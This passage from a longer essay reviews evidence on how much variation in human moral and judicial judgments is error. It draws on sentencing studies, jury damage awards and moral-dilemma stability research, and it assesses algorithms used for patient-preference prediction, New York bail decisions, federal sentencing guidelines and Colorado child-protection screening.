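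*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that an algorithm with limited information predicted patients' preferences with at most 70.6% accuracy. The older figure for relatives is 68%. The difference would mean about three more correct predictions per hundred patients, though the two figures come from different studies. On this evidence, such an algorithm can match people who know the patient well, but the result doesn't show a large improvement and covers only one medical emergency.

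Some critics object that predicting a patient's preferences from other people's answers doesn't respect her as an individual, even when the prediction is correct. Earp and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, Savulescu, Rid and Wendler, therefore want to train a language model on material by or about the patient, such as her own writing, which would be much closer to a model of her own judgments. As of April 2026 they hadn't finished a detailed prototype, so nobody knows whether it would be more accurate than the survey-based version. They also accept that the wording of a question can affect a language model's answer.

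Researchers can't check a prediction with a patient who has lost the capacity to decide, so they ask healthy people what they would want in imagined situations and see whether the algorithm or a relative predicts the answers better. This is a fair comparison, but people may want something different when they are actually ill. Even a patient who recovers might not give the answer she would have given before she lost capacity.

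An algorithm trained instead on records of real treatment decisions might count mistrust of medicine as a wish for more treatment. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* attributes this to cultural differences in what people want and to historical mistrust of medicine.

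Patients also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most people's wishes about end-of-life care were stable, but about 30% changed theirs in unpredictable ways. An algorithm with an exact model of what a patient wanted last year could therefore be wrong about what she would want now, and so could her husband. Earp and colleagues welcome the suggestion of using the predictor earlier, to draft a patient's written instructions while she can still read and correct them.

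## How much of the variation in human moral judgment is error

If one judge gives a bank robber 3 years and another gives the same robber 8, there are four possible explanations. The judges may have different values, for example if one cares most about protecting the public and the other about helping the robber reform. They may share the same values but disagree about the facts, such as whether prison makes people less likely to reoffend. One of them may have thought about robbery sentences last year and changed her mind. Or the difference may be due to chance, if something irrelevant such as tiredness or the wording of a report tipped the decision.

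Of the sources of variation in moral judgment, only chance counts as error by almost everyone's standards. Disagreement about facts also involves a mistake, since at most one of two contradictory beliefs is true, but better information could correct it without a rule. When someone changes their mind after reflection, the new judgment may be an improvement. A difference in values involves an error only if the question has one right answer, which people who believe in reasonable disagreement or parity deny.

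| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Different values | People with the same facts disagree, and each gives the same answer when asked again |
| Different views of the facts | The disagreement shrinks when people get better information |
| A considered change of mind | The new answer lasts, and the person can give a reason for it |
| Chance | The same person goes back and forth, or an irrelevant detail changes the answer |

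### Judges with different aims

The 3.5-year gap between randomly chosen judges, mentioned earlier, comes from *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981), which also gives the best evidence about why judges disagree. It reports interviews with 264 federal judges, who sentenced sixteen imaginary bank robbers and fraudsters based on seven facts about each, including age, criminal record and the amount of money involved. The main analysis covers 208 of the judges.

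Differences between the cases accounted for 45% of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) in prison terms. Another 21% came from some judges being harsher overall (level noise). The remaining 34% came mostly from judges reacting differently to particular cases (pattern noise) and partly from chance. So up to 55% of the variance came from differences between judges.

Much of the pattern noise was systematic. The judges disagreed most about how much worse robbery is than fraud, then about how much a criminal record should count. Six differences of this kind made up 22.8% of the total variance. The U.S. Sentencing Commission describes a similar pattern in the 1974 sentencing experiment, where some judges were lenient with drug traffickers and harsh with white-collar criminals, and others did the reverse. But Partridge and Eldridge, who reported on that experiment for the Federal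 Judicial Center, concluded that disagreements about the issues in the cases did not noticeably affect the extent of disparity. The 1981 design was better suited to finding such an effect because it varied each fact independently of the others.

Subtracting 22.8% from 34% leaves 11.2% for chance and more complicated differences between judges. That figure probably understates chance, because a few random choices among sixteen sentences can look like a preference. Sixteen sentences allow fifteen independent comparisons per judge, and the six differences use six of them. If the other nine contain only chance, then chance accounts for about 11.2 × 15/9, or 19%, of the total variance. That is about a third of the 55% that had to do with the judge, so roughly two-thirds of the disagreement came from stable differences between judges. Some of that two-thirds may be mood, though, because each judge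 sentenced all sixteen offenders in a single interview, so a judge having a bad day would look like a harsh judge.

The judges also named their main aim for some of the sentences. A majority agreed on the aim in only three of the sixteen cases. One case involved a young man with no record who had followed others into an armed robbery in which a victim was badly hurt. Thirty-nine percent of the judges wanted mainly to deter other people, 25% wanted to rehabilitate him, and the rest wanted to deter him personally, punish him or keep him off the streets. When aims made a clear difference to prison terms, judges who wanted to keep the offender off the streets usually gave the longest terms and those who wanted to rehabilitate him usually gave the shortest. But the judges named their aims after choosing the sentences, so some may have been rationalizing.

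Some of the apparent disagreement about values was disagreement about facts. In a further analysis of 116 judges, their general opinions and the region where they worked explained about 40% of the variance in how harsh they were on average. Beliefs about how well the system achieved its goals explained 15 percentage points, and the importance judges gave to those goals, together with their politics, explained about 11. For example, judges who believed that the system reformed criminals gave longer sentences. Because judges disagreed about what prison does, some must have been wrong, and research could help to show which. The exact figures are uncertain because the sample was small and the researchers used a statistical procedure to select the most predictive opinions.

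None of these judges broke a rule by following their own values. As *Questioning Blackmun's Thesis* explains, American judges were free until the 1970s to adopt their own theory of punishment. Calling the resulting differences errors is therefore as much a criticism of the system that gave judges this freedom as of the judges themselves.

### Shared outrage, scattered dollars

People who agree about values and facts can still give different answers if they turn their feelings into numbers differently. Clancy and colleagues found that judges disagreed about how severe a given sentence is. Two judges may agree on how bad a fraud was, but one may think 3 years in prison is severe while the other thinks it is mild.

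Kahneman, Sunstein and the management professor David Schkade studied this problem in awards of punitive damages, the money that a civil court may order a wrongdoer to pay as punishment, on top of compensation. For *Assessing Punitive Damages* (1997), they asked 899 people eligible for jury service to consider cases about dangerous products. They compared awards in dollars with ratings on scales that had fixed endpoints. One scale ran from 0, for completely acceptable behavior by the company, to 6, for absolutely outrageous behavior.

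The researchers then used a computer to group the participants into imaginary juries and took the median answer in each. Whether their members were rich or poor, Black or white, old or young, the juries largely agreed about how outrageous each company's behavior was and how severely to punish it. But they disagreed about how many dollars to award. In *The outrage heuristic*, Sunstein (2024) says that a jury that rates a company's conduct as a 4 might award $500,000, $2 million or $10 million.

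Jurors' awards vary because dollar amounts have a minimum but no maximum, and jurors get no reference point for what counts as a severe award. If one juror thinks of $1 million as severe and another thinks of $10 million, their awards will differ tenfold even if their values are identical. People's ratings of the brightness of lights also vary when the scale has no upper limit, but they agree much better once the experimenter tells them what number to give one particular light. *Noisy Law (2025)* suggests that environmental fines and libel damages may be noisy for similar reasons.

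Real awards can vary just as much. *Punitive Damages* describes two identical cases against BMW in Alabama, before the same judge, in which one jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other awarded none.

This kind of variation is a good candidate for error, because nobody's moral principles say that "severe" means $10 million. It is also easy to remove without overriding anyone's values. Sunstein and colleagues suggest that jurors could rate the conduct on a limited scale, and a formula based on the whole population's answers could convert the rating into dollars. Jurors would still make the moral judgment but would not have to translate it into a dollar amount, which people do badly.

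Sunstein and colleagues say that people might agree less about sexual harassment or racial discrimination. Individual jurors also disagreed more than the juries did, because each jury's answer was the median of six or twelve people's answers, which hides much of the disagreement between them. Exxon funded the study while appealing a $5 billion punitive award over the Exxon Valdez oil spill.

Discussion doesn't solve the problem. In a later experiment, about 3,000 people gave their own verdicts and then deliberated in groups of six. In a case about a defective yacht, the typical award rose from $450,000 before discussion to $1 million after it. In 27% of cases, the group's award matched or exceeded the highest that any member had wanted beforehand. The jurors may have heard good arguments, but those should sometimes lower awards, and awards tended to rise overall, even when they were low.

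### Disagreeing with oneself

Each person in the kidney experiments judged the same patients many times, so the results can separate stable disagreement between people from inconsistency within one person. Boerstler and colleagues used three pairs of patients that they expected to be easy to choose between and three that they expected to be hard. In the main study, participants made their usual choice at least 99% of the time on the easy pairs, but only 86% to 88% of the time on the hard ones. Across the main study and a smaller one, participants departed from their usual choice on the hard pairs about 10% to 18% of the time.

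These figures make people look more consistent than they are. If someone who picks Patient A 86% of the time is asked twice, her two answers will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Haste doesn't seem to cause the inconsistency. On the pair described at the start, people averaged 9.1 seconds when they gave their usual answer and 13.7 seconds when they didn't.

We can use the published figures for that pair to estimate how much of the variation was within people. If someone picks one patient a share *s* of the time, the variance of that person's answers is *s*(1 − *s*). This averages about 0.10 across the participants. The variance of all the answers pooled is 0.53 × 0.47, or about 0.25. So about 40% of the variation came from people contradicting themselves and 60% from steady differences between people. The other two hard pairs give similar results.

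Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a model to each participant's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed about 80% of the time, while models of different people agreed about 73% of the time. The gap between these figures may understate how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the models of different people used answers from all the sessions and so were more precise. When the researchers generated answers from a perfectly consistent rule, models from different sessions agreed only 89% of the time.

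Some of the inconsistency might come from people changing their minds for good reasons. If so, a person's answers should differ more as time passes, whereas chance should cause as many contradictions after a day as after two weeks. Keswani and colleagues found a little drift among their 404 participants. Models of the same person agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart. Overall, participants departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair.

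The researchers divided the participants by whether their answers to repeated pairs were steady and whether the weights they gave to the patients' features were steady:

| | Steady weights | Changing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Steady answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Wavering answers | 55 people | 153 people |

People with steady answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or were getting bored. The 55 people in the bottom left of the table kept using many features in much the same way but still wavered, which looks more like chance. The 153 in the bottom right changed the weight they gave each feature a great deal from session to session. The table splits people at the median, so it doesn't show how common wavering is in general.

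Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one person to save others, and again about a week later. On average, 14% of people switched sides on a given dilemma. The figure ranged from 8% for a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs to 20% for a bystander who could divert poisonous gas away from five workers and toward one. The average switch was about 3.6 points on a scale from 1 to 7, which is more than a small adjustment around the middle.

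Most of the 288 participants came back for a third round. A considered change of mind should last, but people who had changed their answer once were more likely to change it again. Only 16% said they had changed their mind about any dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and they made less than a fifth of the changes. People can be wrong about why they changed their minds, so the other changes weren't necessarily random. Still, there is little evidence that most of the changes were considered.

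All three studies asked lay people about imaginary cases, but the English magistrates' answers to duplicate bail cases suggest that professionals waver too.

### Wording and order

Researchers can also test whether chance affects moral judgments by changing a detail that shouldn't matter. In one classic experiment, some people read that diverting a runaway trolley would save five people, and others read that it would kill one. The facts were the same, but people's answers depended on the wording.

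*Valence Framing Effects on Moral Judgments* (McDonald et al., 2021) combined 146 experiments of this kind with almost 50,000 participants. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. An effect of 0.22 would shift an even split of opinion under one wording to about 59–41 under the other, and an effect of 0.50 would shift it to about 69–31.

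Most of these experiments showed each wording to a different group. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that this design can't show how many people the wording affects. If 50% of one group and 59% of another approve of an action, at least 9% of people would presumably answer differently under the other wording. But the number could be much higher if the wording pushes some people one way and some the other. To find out, researchers have to show both versions to the same people.

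People can even reverse their judgment of which of two actions is more moral when researchers ask them to give their answer in a different but equivalent way. Landy, Lemli and colleagues found this in *Moral preference reversals*, which reports six studies with 719 participants.

The order in which people consider cases also affects their judgments. People who have just considered pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley tend to become stricter about diverting the trolley with a switch. Learning alone shouldn't leave people with different views depending on which case came first, because everyone has the same information after considering both, even if the first case could reveal something about the second.

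Training in philosophy doesn't seem to make moral judgments less sensitive to the order in which cases are presented. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared 324 philosophers with 753 other academics and 1,389 people outside universities. Order affected judgments about equally in all three groups, and it also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a 2015 follow-up, neither time to reflect nor familiarity with the trolley problem made philosophers less susceptible. These results make it less likely that any group of moral experts has judgments free of noise.

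But not every reported influence is well supported. In a well-known experiment, researchers hypnotized people to feel disgust at an ordinary word, and some then condemned a student for choosing interesting discussion topics. Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined 50 studies of disgust and moral judgment and found an average effect of only 0.11 standard deviations, which disappeared when they corrected for publication bias.

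### The hungry judges

The most famous evidence of chance in real courts comes from Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analyzed 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session. The approval rate fell to nearly zero by the end and returned to about 65% after a food break. Many people concluded that prisoners were staying in jail because their judges were hungry or tired.

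The legal researchers Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of the cases wasn't random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without lawyers usually went last. These prisoners won about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with lawyers. Danziger and his colleagues responded that the pattern remained when they controlled for legal representation.

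Andreas Glöckner (2016) found another possible explanation. Granting a request took longer than refusing one, about 7 minutes compared with 5. Suppose a judge has 6 minutes left before lunch and can tell roughly how long the next case will take. She might leave a promising request until after the break but still deal with a hopeless one. The last rulings in a session would then be mostly refusals even if hunger had no effect. Glöckner's simulations suggest that this could account for much of the decline.

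The effect is suspiciously large. The psychologist Daniël Lakens calculated that it was about 2 standard deviations, similar to the difference in height between men and women. If hunger changed decisions that much, we would notice its effects everywhere before lunch. Hunger or tiredness may well have some effect on judges, but this study doesn't show how much, and the case for consistent rules is stronger without citing it.

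### Why hard cases are the least stable

The model that Boerstler and colleagues used for people's choices helps to explain why the wavering is mostly in hard cases. It gives each patient a score based on the features that the person cares about. If *d* is the gap between the scores, then

probability of choosing the patient with the higher score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

When the two patients' scores are equal, the person picks each patient half the time. With a gap of 2 between the scores, the person picks the higher-scoring patient 88% of the time, and with a gap of 5, more than 99% of the time. The same random influences thus cause contradictions in 12% of answers to a close case but almost none in a clear one. People can therefore be less consistent about hard cases without being more careless about them. As the model predicts, participants with larger gaps between their scores for a hard pair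 were more consistent about that pair.

Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that answers to sacrificial dilemmas were about as stable as answers to two general questionnaires about morality. Stability seems to depend on how evenly balanced a question is for the person answering it, and ordinary moral questions can be evenly balanced too.

A case that seems close to one person may not be close. A surgeon's wavering between two patients looks the same whether their claims are nearly equal or she doesn't understand their medical prospects. In the first case she loses little by her own standards whichever patient she picks, but in the second one choice could be much worse than the other.

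### What share is error

On the rough estimates above, chance accounts for about a third of the disagreement between judges in the 1981 study, and wavering for about 40% of the variation on hard kidney cases. Most of the wavering is probably error, since people seem to have thought through few of their changes. The rest of the variation is settled differences. Some of those are errors too, such as false beliefs about whether prison reforms people and arbitrary ideas of what counts as a severe punishment. The remainder is a difference in values, and nobody has measured how large it is.

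The comparison between judges and rules can reverse depending on whether that remainder counts as error. Suppose judges' sentences for the same case have a variance of 100, with 35 from chance and 65 from settled disagreement. Suppose also that if there is one right answer, it is the judges' average. The table compares the judges with a single rule that gives their average sentence, and with a separate model of each judge that removes only that judge's chance variation.

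| Mean squared error, measured from | Judges | One rule for everyone | A model of each judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer | 100 | 0 | 65 |
| Each judge's own settled view | 35 | 65 | 0 |

The single rule does much better than the judges if there is one right answer. It does worse if each judge's settled view is a legitimate standard, because it removes the judges' chance errors but replaces most of their considered views with someone else's. The noise is the same in both rows, so measuring it more precisely won't settle which row to use. Supporters of a single rule have to argue either that the judges' settled views are mistaken or that a defendant's claim to the same sentence as similar defendants matters more than those views.

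## What happened when rules were tested on bail, sentencing and child protection

Some moral decisions depend partly on predictions. A judge who sets bail has to guess whether the defendant will return to court, and a child protection agency has to guess which children are in danger. Researchers can later check such predictions, so they can test whether a rule is accurate as well as consistent. Sentencing is harder to check this way, but the United States introduced a binding sentencing rule in 1987 and made it optional in 2005, so researchers can study how the rule affected differences between judges.

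### Bail in New York

The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues ran the best-known test, published in 2018 as *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using records of arrests in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013. Rambachan and Ludwig, who later analyzed the same records in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (2024), report that about 758,000 of the 1.46 million arrests led to a pretrial release decision. State law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court. Judges released about three-quarters of defendants, and about 15% of those released missed a court date.

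Kleinberg and colleagues built an algorithm to predict which defendants would miss court. It used the defendant's current charge, criminal record and any earlier missed court dates, all of which judges also had, plus age but not race. They trained it on some of the released defendants and tested it on others.

Sunstein recounts in Blog of the APA that judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear in court and 62.7% were rearrested.

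The researchers then simulated letting the algorithm decide. If it jailed as many people as the judges did, failures to appear in court would fall by up to 24.7%, from about 113 to about 85 per 1,000 defendants. That is a large improvement, but the study uses "crime" as shorthand for failures to appear, and a missed court date is much less serious than that word suggests. If the algorithm kept failures to appear at the same level, it could jail up to 41.9% fewer people. Simulated arrests for new offenses, including violent ones, also fell.

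### The defendants whose outcomes nobody saw

The records used in these simulations are incomplete, because a court learns whether a defendant comes back only if the judge releases him. When an algorithm would release someone the judge jailed, there is no outcome to score its decision against.

Jailed defendants might not have behaved like released defendants with similar records, because judges see things that the records leave out. Suppose two defendants have identical files, but one tells the judge that he plans to leave the state. She jails him and releases the other. The released man's good behavior is then little evidence of what the jailed man would have done.

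Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. New York assigns cases to whichever judge is working that shift, so within the same courtroom and period, lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Rambachan and Ludwig checked the records for this similarity and also relied on it.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A strict judge releases 80 out of a similar 100, and 15 miss court. The strict judge jails 10 more people and prevents 3 missed court dates. An algorithm could instead start with the lenient judge's 90 released defendants and jail the 10 with the highest predicted risk. We know whether each of those 10 missed court, because the lenient judge released them all. If 6 did, the algorithm would have prevented twice as many missed dates as the strict judge by jailing the same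 number of people.

The real results were similar. If the stricter judges had used predicted risk to choose which additional defendants to jail, they could have achieved the same reduction in crime by jailing only 48.2% as many of them, or a 75.8% larger reduction by jailing the same number.

This comparison is convincing because it uses only observed outcomes, but it tests only whether an algorithm can better choose whom to jail. To show that a court could safely release people whom even lenient judges jail, the researchers had to make an assumption about how those people would have behaved. The 41.9% figure depends on such an assumption, so it is less certain than the finding about strict judges.

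### Noise or misjudgment

The strict judges in New York jailed more people than the lenient judges did, and the additional people came from all levels of risk. If the judges had differed only in how harsh they were, the additional people would have been the riskiest of those the lenient judges released. So the strict judges also ranked defendants wrongly, which could come from noise, from mistakes that judges share, or from both.

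To separate the two, Kleinberg and colleagues used a method similar to the one Goldberg had used with psychologists. They fitted a model to the judges' own release decisions and simulated jailing the defendants it predicted the judges were most likely to jail. This did much better than the judges' actual decisions, so inconsistency was part of the problem. But they fitted the model to many judges at once, so the inconsistency includes lasting differences between judges as well as one judge's changes of mood.

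The model of the judges did worse than the algorithm that predicted missed court dates, because it also copied the judges' shared mistakes. Sunstein calls one of these "Current Offense Bias", in which judges treat high-risk defendants as low-risk when the current charge is minor, and low-risk defendants as high-risk when the charge is serious. Ludwig and Mullainathan found another in a study of mugshots. Judges were more likely to release defendants who looked well-groomed or had fuller faces, even after the researchers controlled for race, skin color and other demographic facts. A rule that averaged the judges' decisions would be perfectly consistent but would still make both errors.

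Some decisions that look like mistakes may be deliberate leniency. A judge may know that a 19-year-old is likely to miss court and release him anyway because jail is so damaging at that age. Rambachan and Ludwig designed a test that allows for this. They compared defendants within groups, such as those of the same race and age range, and asked whether any consistent degree of leniency, combined with any private information the judge might have had, could explain the decisions. If a judge jails people from a low-risk subgroup while releasing people from a subgroup that misses court far more often, leniency toward the young can't be the reason, because everyone in the comparison is in the same age range.

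Among the 25 judges who heard the most cases, at least 20% failed the test because they treated low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike. The result depends on which characteristics judges are allowed to consider for reasons other than risk. Rambachan and Ludwig tried race, age and whether the charge was a felony, but a judge who is lenient toward people with families out of kindness could still look mistaken. The 20% figure is a minimum, and it doesn't measure how large the other judges' mistakes are.

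Removing noise would have helped in New York, but much of the improvement came from using better weights than the judges did. Those weights could be found only because the court records which defendants return to court.

### Risk scores in real courtrooms

A simulation assumes that the court follows the algorithm, but in practice a judge sees the score and decides. Kentucky has required judges to consider a risk score in bail decisions since 2011. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that this led to only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates didn't fall.

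Virginia introduced risk scores in sentencing, partly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac found no detectable fall in imprisonment or in reoffending. Judges often gave young offenders shorter sentences than their scores implied. This may have been a moral judgment rather than a mistake, since many people consider young offenders less to blame even though they are more likely to reoffend.

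Neither state let a formula decide, so these disappointing results don't show that the New York simulation was wrong. But they do show that a court can adopt a risk tool without getting the simulated gains. Judges can also make an accurate score less useful by overriding it. In one study of bail decisions, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023).

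New York changed the conditions for setting bail in 2019, and Rambachan and Ludwig caution that their findings may not describe the state's courts since then.

### The federal sentencing guidelines

In 1984 the Democratic senator Edward Kennedy and the Republican Strom Thurmond sponsored a law to make federal sentences more equal. Liberals wanted equal treatment, and conservatives also thought that many judges were too lenient. The law created a commission whose guidelines took effect in November 1987. The guidelines are built around a grid of 258 boxes, with the seriousness of the crime on one axis and the offender's record on the other. Each box gives a range of sentences. The top of the range is only about 25% above the bottom, and judges could go outside it only in limited circumstances.

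To see whether the guidelines worked, researchers measured how much a defendant's sentence still depended on the judge. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) compared judges in the same district office. Many courts assign cases at random, so over many cases judges' average sentences should be similar unless some judges are harsher. The expected difference between two typical judges' averages fell from about 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87 to about 11%, or 3.9 months, in 1988–93, when the guidelines were in effect. *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparity* (Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, 1999) also found a modest reduction.

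The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, in *United States v. Booker*. *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2014) compares sentences before and after the ruling, using the records of almost 400,000 defendants. When the guidelines were binding, a relatively harsh judge gave sentences about 2.8 months longer than an average judge would have. After *Booker*, that difference roughly doubled.

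Differences between judges fell when the rule became binding and grew when it stopped being binding, so the rule was probably responsible. But Congress also passed mandatory minimum sentences for most drug crimes starting in the mid-1980s, and these may explain some of the initial fall.

Averages capture only level noise and miss pattern noise, which is why a gap of 4.9 months looks so small beside the 3.5 years between randomly chosen judges in the 1981 study, where every judge sentenced the same offenders. The grid fixes how much worse one crime is than another, so it may well have reduced pattern noise by more than these figures suggest, but the averages can't show whether it did.

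### What the guidelines left out

Critics complain that the guidelines moved discretion from judges to prosecutors instead of removing it. In an example from Anderson and colleagues, one prosecutor might charge a defendant in a way that brings a mandatory minimum of ten years, while another might charge the same defendant in a way that leads to five. A judge could have offset this difference under the old system, but mostly can't under a binding grid because the charge has already settled the sentence.

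This complaint could be right even though measured differences between judges fell. When a court assigns cases at random, every judge gets a similar mix of cases from harsh and lenient prosecutors, so comparing judges doesn't reveal differences between prosecutors. Even if every judge sentenced in the same way, a defendant's sentence could still depend on who charged them. The police can affect the sentence too, for example by choosing the quantity of drugs to offer in an undercover sting. Anderson and colleagues thought such differences were likely but very difficult to measure.

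A second complaint is that the guidelines made sentences uniformly severe. The published figures imply that the average sentence rose from about 29 months before the guidelines (when 4.9 months was 17% of the average) to about 35 months afterwards (when 3.9 months was 11%). Time served probably rose by more than this, since the same law abolished parole for new federal offenders.

If judges' averages follow a bell curve, a typical gap of 4.9 months corresponds to level noise of about 4.3 months, and a gap of 3.9 months to about 3.5. The error equation uses the squares of these noise figures, about 19 and 12, so the guidelines reduced this part of the error by about 7. An added bias of 2.6 months would cancel that benefit, because 2.6 squared is also about 7. For comparison, the average sentence rose by around 6 months.

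| | Before the guidelines | Under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Average sentence (approximate) | 29 months | 35 months |
| Level noise² | 19 | 12 |
| Bias², if 29 months was right | 0 | 36 |
| Bias², if 35 months was right | 36 | 0 |

The guidelines made sentencing worse by this measure if the old average was about right. But if the old sentences were too lenient, as many conservatives believed, the guidelines improved both consistency and severity. The calculation is crude, because it leaves out pattern noise and because some of the increase may reflect more serious cases. Still, it shows that a fall in noise is weak evidence that a rule improved sentencing when the rule also changed average severity.

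Cocaine sentences are the clearest case of a consistent rule that many people came to see as unjust. Federal law treated one gram of crack like 100 grams of powder cocaine, and most people convicted of crack offenses were Black. Anderson and colleagues don't count the resulting racial gap in sentences as disparity, because every judge who applied the rule correctly produced it. Congress cut the ratio to 18 to 1 in 2010. The change applied to every later case at once, but it came more than twenty years after the first sentences under the old ratio.

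Stephen Trott, a senior Justice Department official who pushed for the guidelines, wrote in 1987 that the law was meant to cure "unwarranted disparity caused by broad judicial discretion". By 1994 he was a judge, and he told the commission that the cure was worse than the disease.

### A randomized trial in child protection

The evidence from courts comes from simulations and before-and-after comparisons, but *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomized trial in child protection, run in a large Colorado county. A team of about five social workers there decides whether to send an investigator in response to each report of possible child abuse or neglect. The county investigates about 30% of reports. A wrong decision either puts a family through an intrusive and unnecessary investigation or leaves a child in danger.

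The researchers gave the teams a score from 1 to 20 for each child in randomly chosen households and withheld it for the others. The score predicts whether the agency will place the child in foster care within two years. This happens to fewer than 0.5% of children with a score of 1, 14% of those with a score of 15 and 48% of those with a score of 20. The score is based mostly on the family's past contact with the agency, which the workers could already look up, and it doesn't use race or the new allegation. Workers were free to ignore it, but according to their notes they looked at it in at least 73% of cases.

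The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months from November 2020. Grimon and Mills tracked what happened to them using hospital records from the whole state. Hospitals record injuries whether or not the agency investigated, so unlike in bail, whether an outcome was recorded didn't depend on the decision being tested.

Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 0.13 per child compared with 0.17. Chance would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time, so this result alone is only suggestive. The main measure, which combined six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect, was 0.05 standard deviations lower, a difference that chance would produce about 5% of the time. The share of children with the worst hospital records was about 0.6%, compared with 1.5%, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.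 The trial found no clear change in how often people reported the children again or in how many went into foster care.

The social workers achieved this by investigating the same number of families as before but choosing different ones. They weren't following the score, since they were no more likely to investigate children with high scores. When workers had the score, investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%, and the children whom the teams decided not to visit had fewer worrying hospital visits later. The teams' notes also mentioned family structure and changes over time more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from having to piece together the family's history, so they could give more attention to the new allegation.

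The trial is good evidence that an algorithm can improve a moral decision with real consequences. It is weaker evidence that consistency helps, because it never tested a fixed rule and the workers' decisions didn't become more mechanical. The benefit may have come from better information or attention.

Grimon and Mills simulated a rule that investigates the 30% of children with the highest scores. They made assumptions that favored the rule. For example, they assumed that when workers investigated a child the rule would have passed over, the child would have been just as safe without a visit. Even so, the rule did no better than workers who had the score, and the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. A score that included the new allegation might do better, but the county's data system didn't make the text of new reports available for the score. The law also requires an investigation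 of some reports, whatever the family's history.

### Racial gaps in investigations

Without seeing the score, workers investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children with similar scores. Among children with below-average scores, the gap was 60 percentage points. When workers could see the score, they investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children, and the researchers found no sign that these children came to more harm.

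But the county is mostly white, and the trial included only about 170 Black children. Some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. The direction of the result was the same in every version of the analysis, but its size is very uncertain.

Gaps in children's health also appeared to shrink. Without the score, Hispanic children, girls and children from low-income families had more of the worrying hospital visits than other children. With it, these gaps were 50% to 80% smaller, but the estimates are so imprecise that the true change could be zero. An earlier version of the study reported a highly significant result for the gaps taken together, but the researchers withdrew it after finding an error in how their software calculated it.

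The simulated rule would have investigated Hispanic and low-income children more often than the workers did, whether or not the workers had the score. The workers and the algorithm each seem to have corrected a tendency in the other.

### How much risk is too much

A court that knows a defendant has a 30% chance of not returning still has to decide whether that is enough to jail him.

We can write the choice as a comparison of two possible mistakes. Let *J* be how bad it is to jail someone who would have returned, and *F* how bad it is to release someone who flees. If the chance of fleeing is *p*, the expected cost of jailing is (1 − *p*) × *J* and the expected cost of releasing is *p* × *F*. Jailing is better when

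*p* > *J* / (*J* + *F*)

| Jailing someone who would have returned is | Jail when the risk is above |
|---|---|
| a quarter as bad as releasing someone who flees | 20% |
| equally bad | 50% |
| three times as bad | 75% |

The defendant with a 30% risk is jailed under the first view and released under the others. Records of missed court dates can improve the estimate of *p*, but they contain no information about *J* or *F*.

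Sunstein (2023), in *Using Algorithms in Governance*, makes the same point about welfare benefits, where an algorithm can refuse people who deserve them or pay people who don't. He says an algorithm may be fine if it pays a million deserving people and three undeserving ones, but is not fine if it pays ten deserving people and a million undeserving ones. Most real choices fall between these extremes, and people will disagree about them.

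The New York simulation partly avoids this problem. Its algorithm could reduce missed court dates without jailing more people, or jail fewer people without more missed dates, so people with very different views about *J* and *F* could all prefer it to the judges. But the court would still have to choose between those two improvements or a mix of the two, and an agency that adopts the tool may make that choice without debate.

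Risk alone may not justify detention. In *Dangerous Defendants*, Mayson finds no clear moral or constitutional distinction between a defendant awaiting trial and an equally dangerous person who hasn't been arrested. If a court wouldn't jail that person for a 30% risk, it needs a reason other than risk to jail the defendant. Applying the same cutoff to all defendants treats them alike but doesn't provide that reason.

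In child protection, the right threshold depends on what the agency will do. A 14% chance that a child will end up in foster care might justify a visit, but few people would remove a child from her parents because of it. A high risk also doesn't mean acting will help. Of the children with the highest score in the Colorado trial, 30% had already had an investigation in the past year, and another visit might have achieved little. Jailing a defendant almost guarantees that he can't flee, whereas an investigator may not be able to protect a child. An agency needs to know how much difference a visit would make, which the score doesn't predict.

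### When the record itself is wrong

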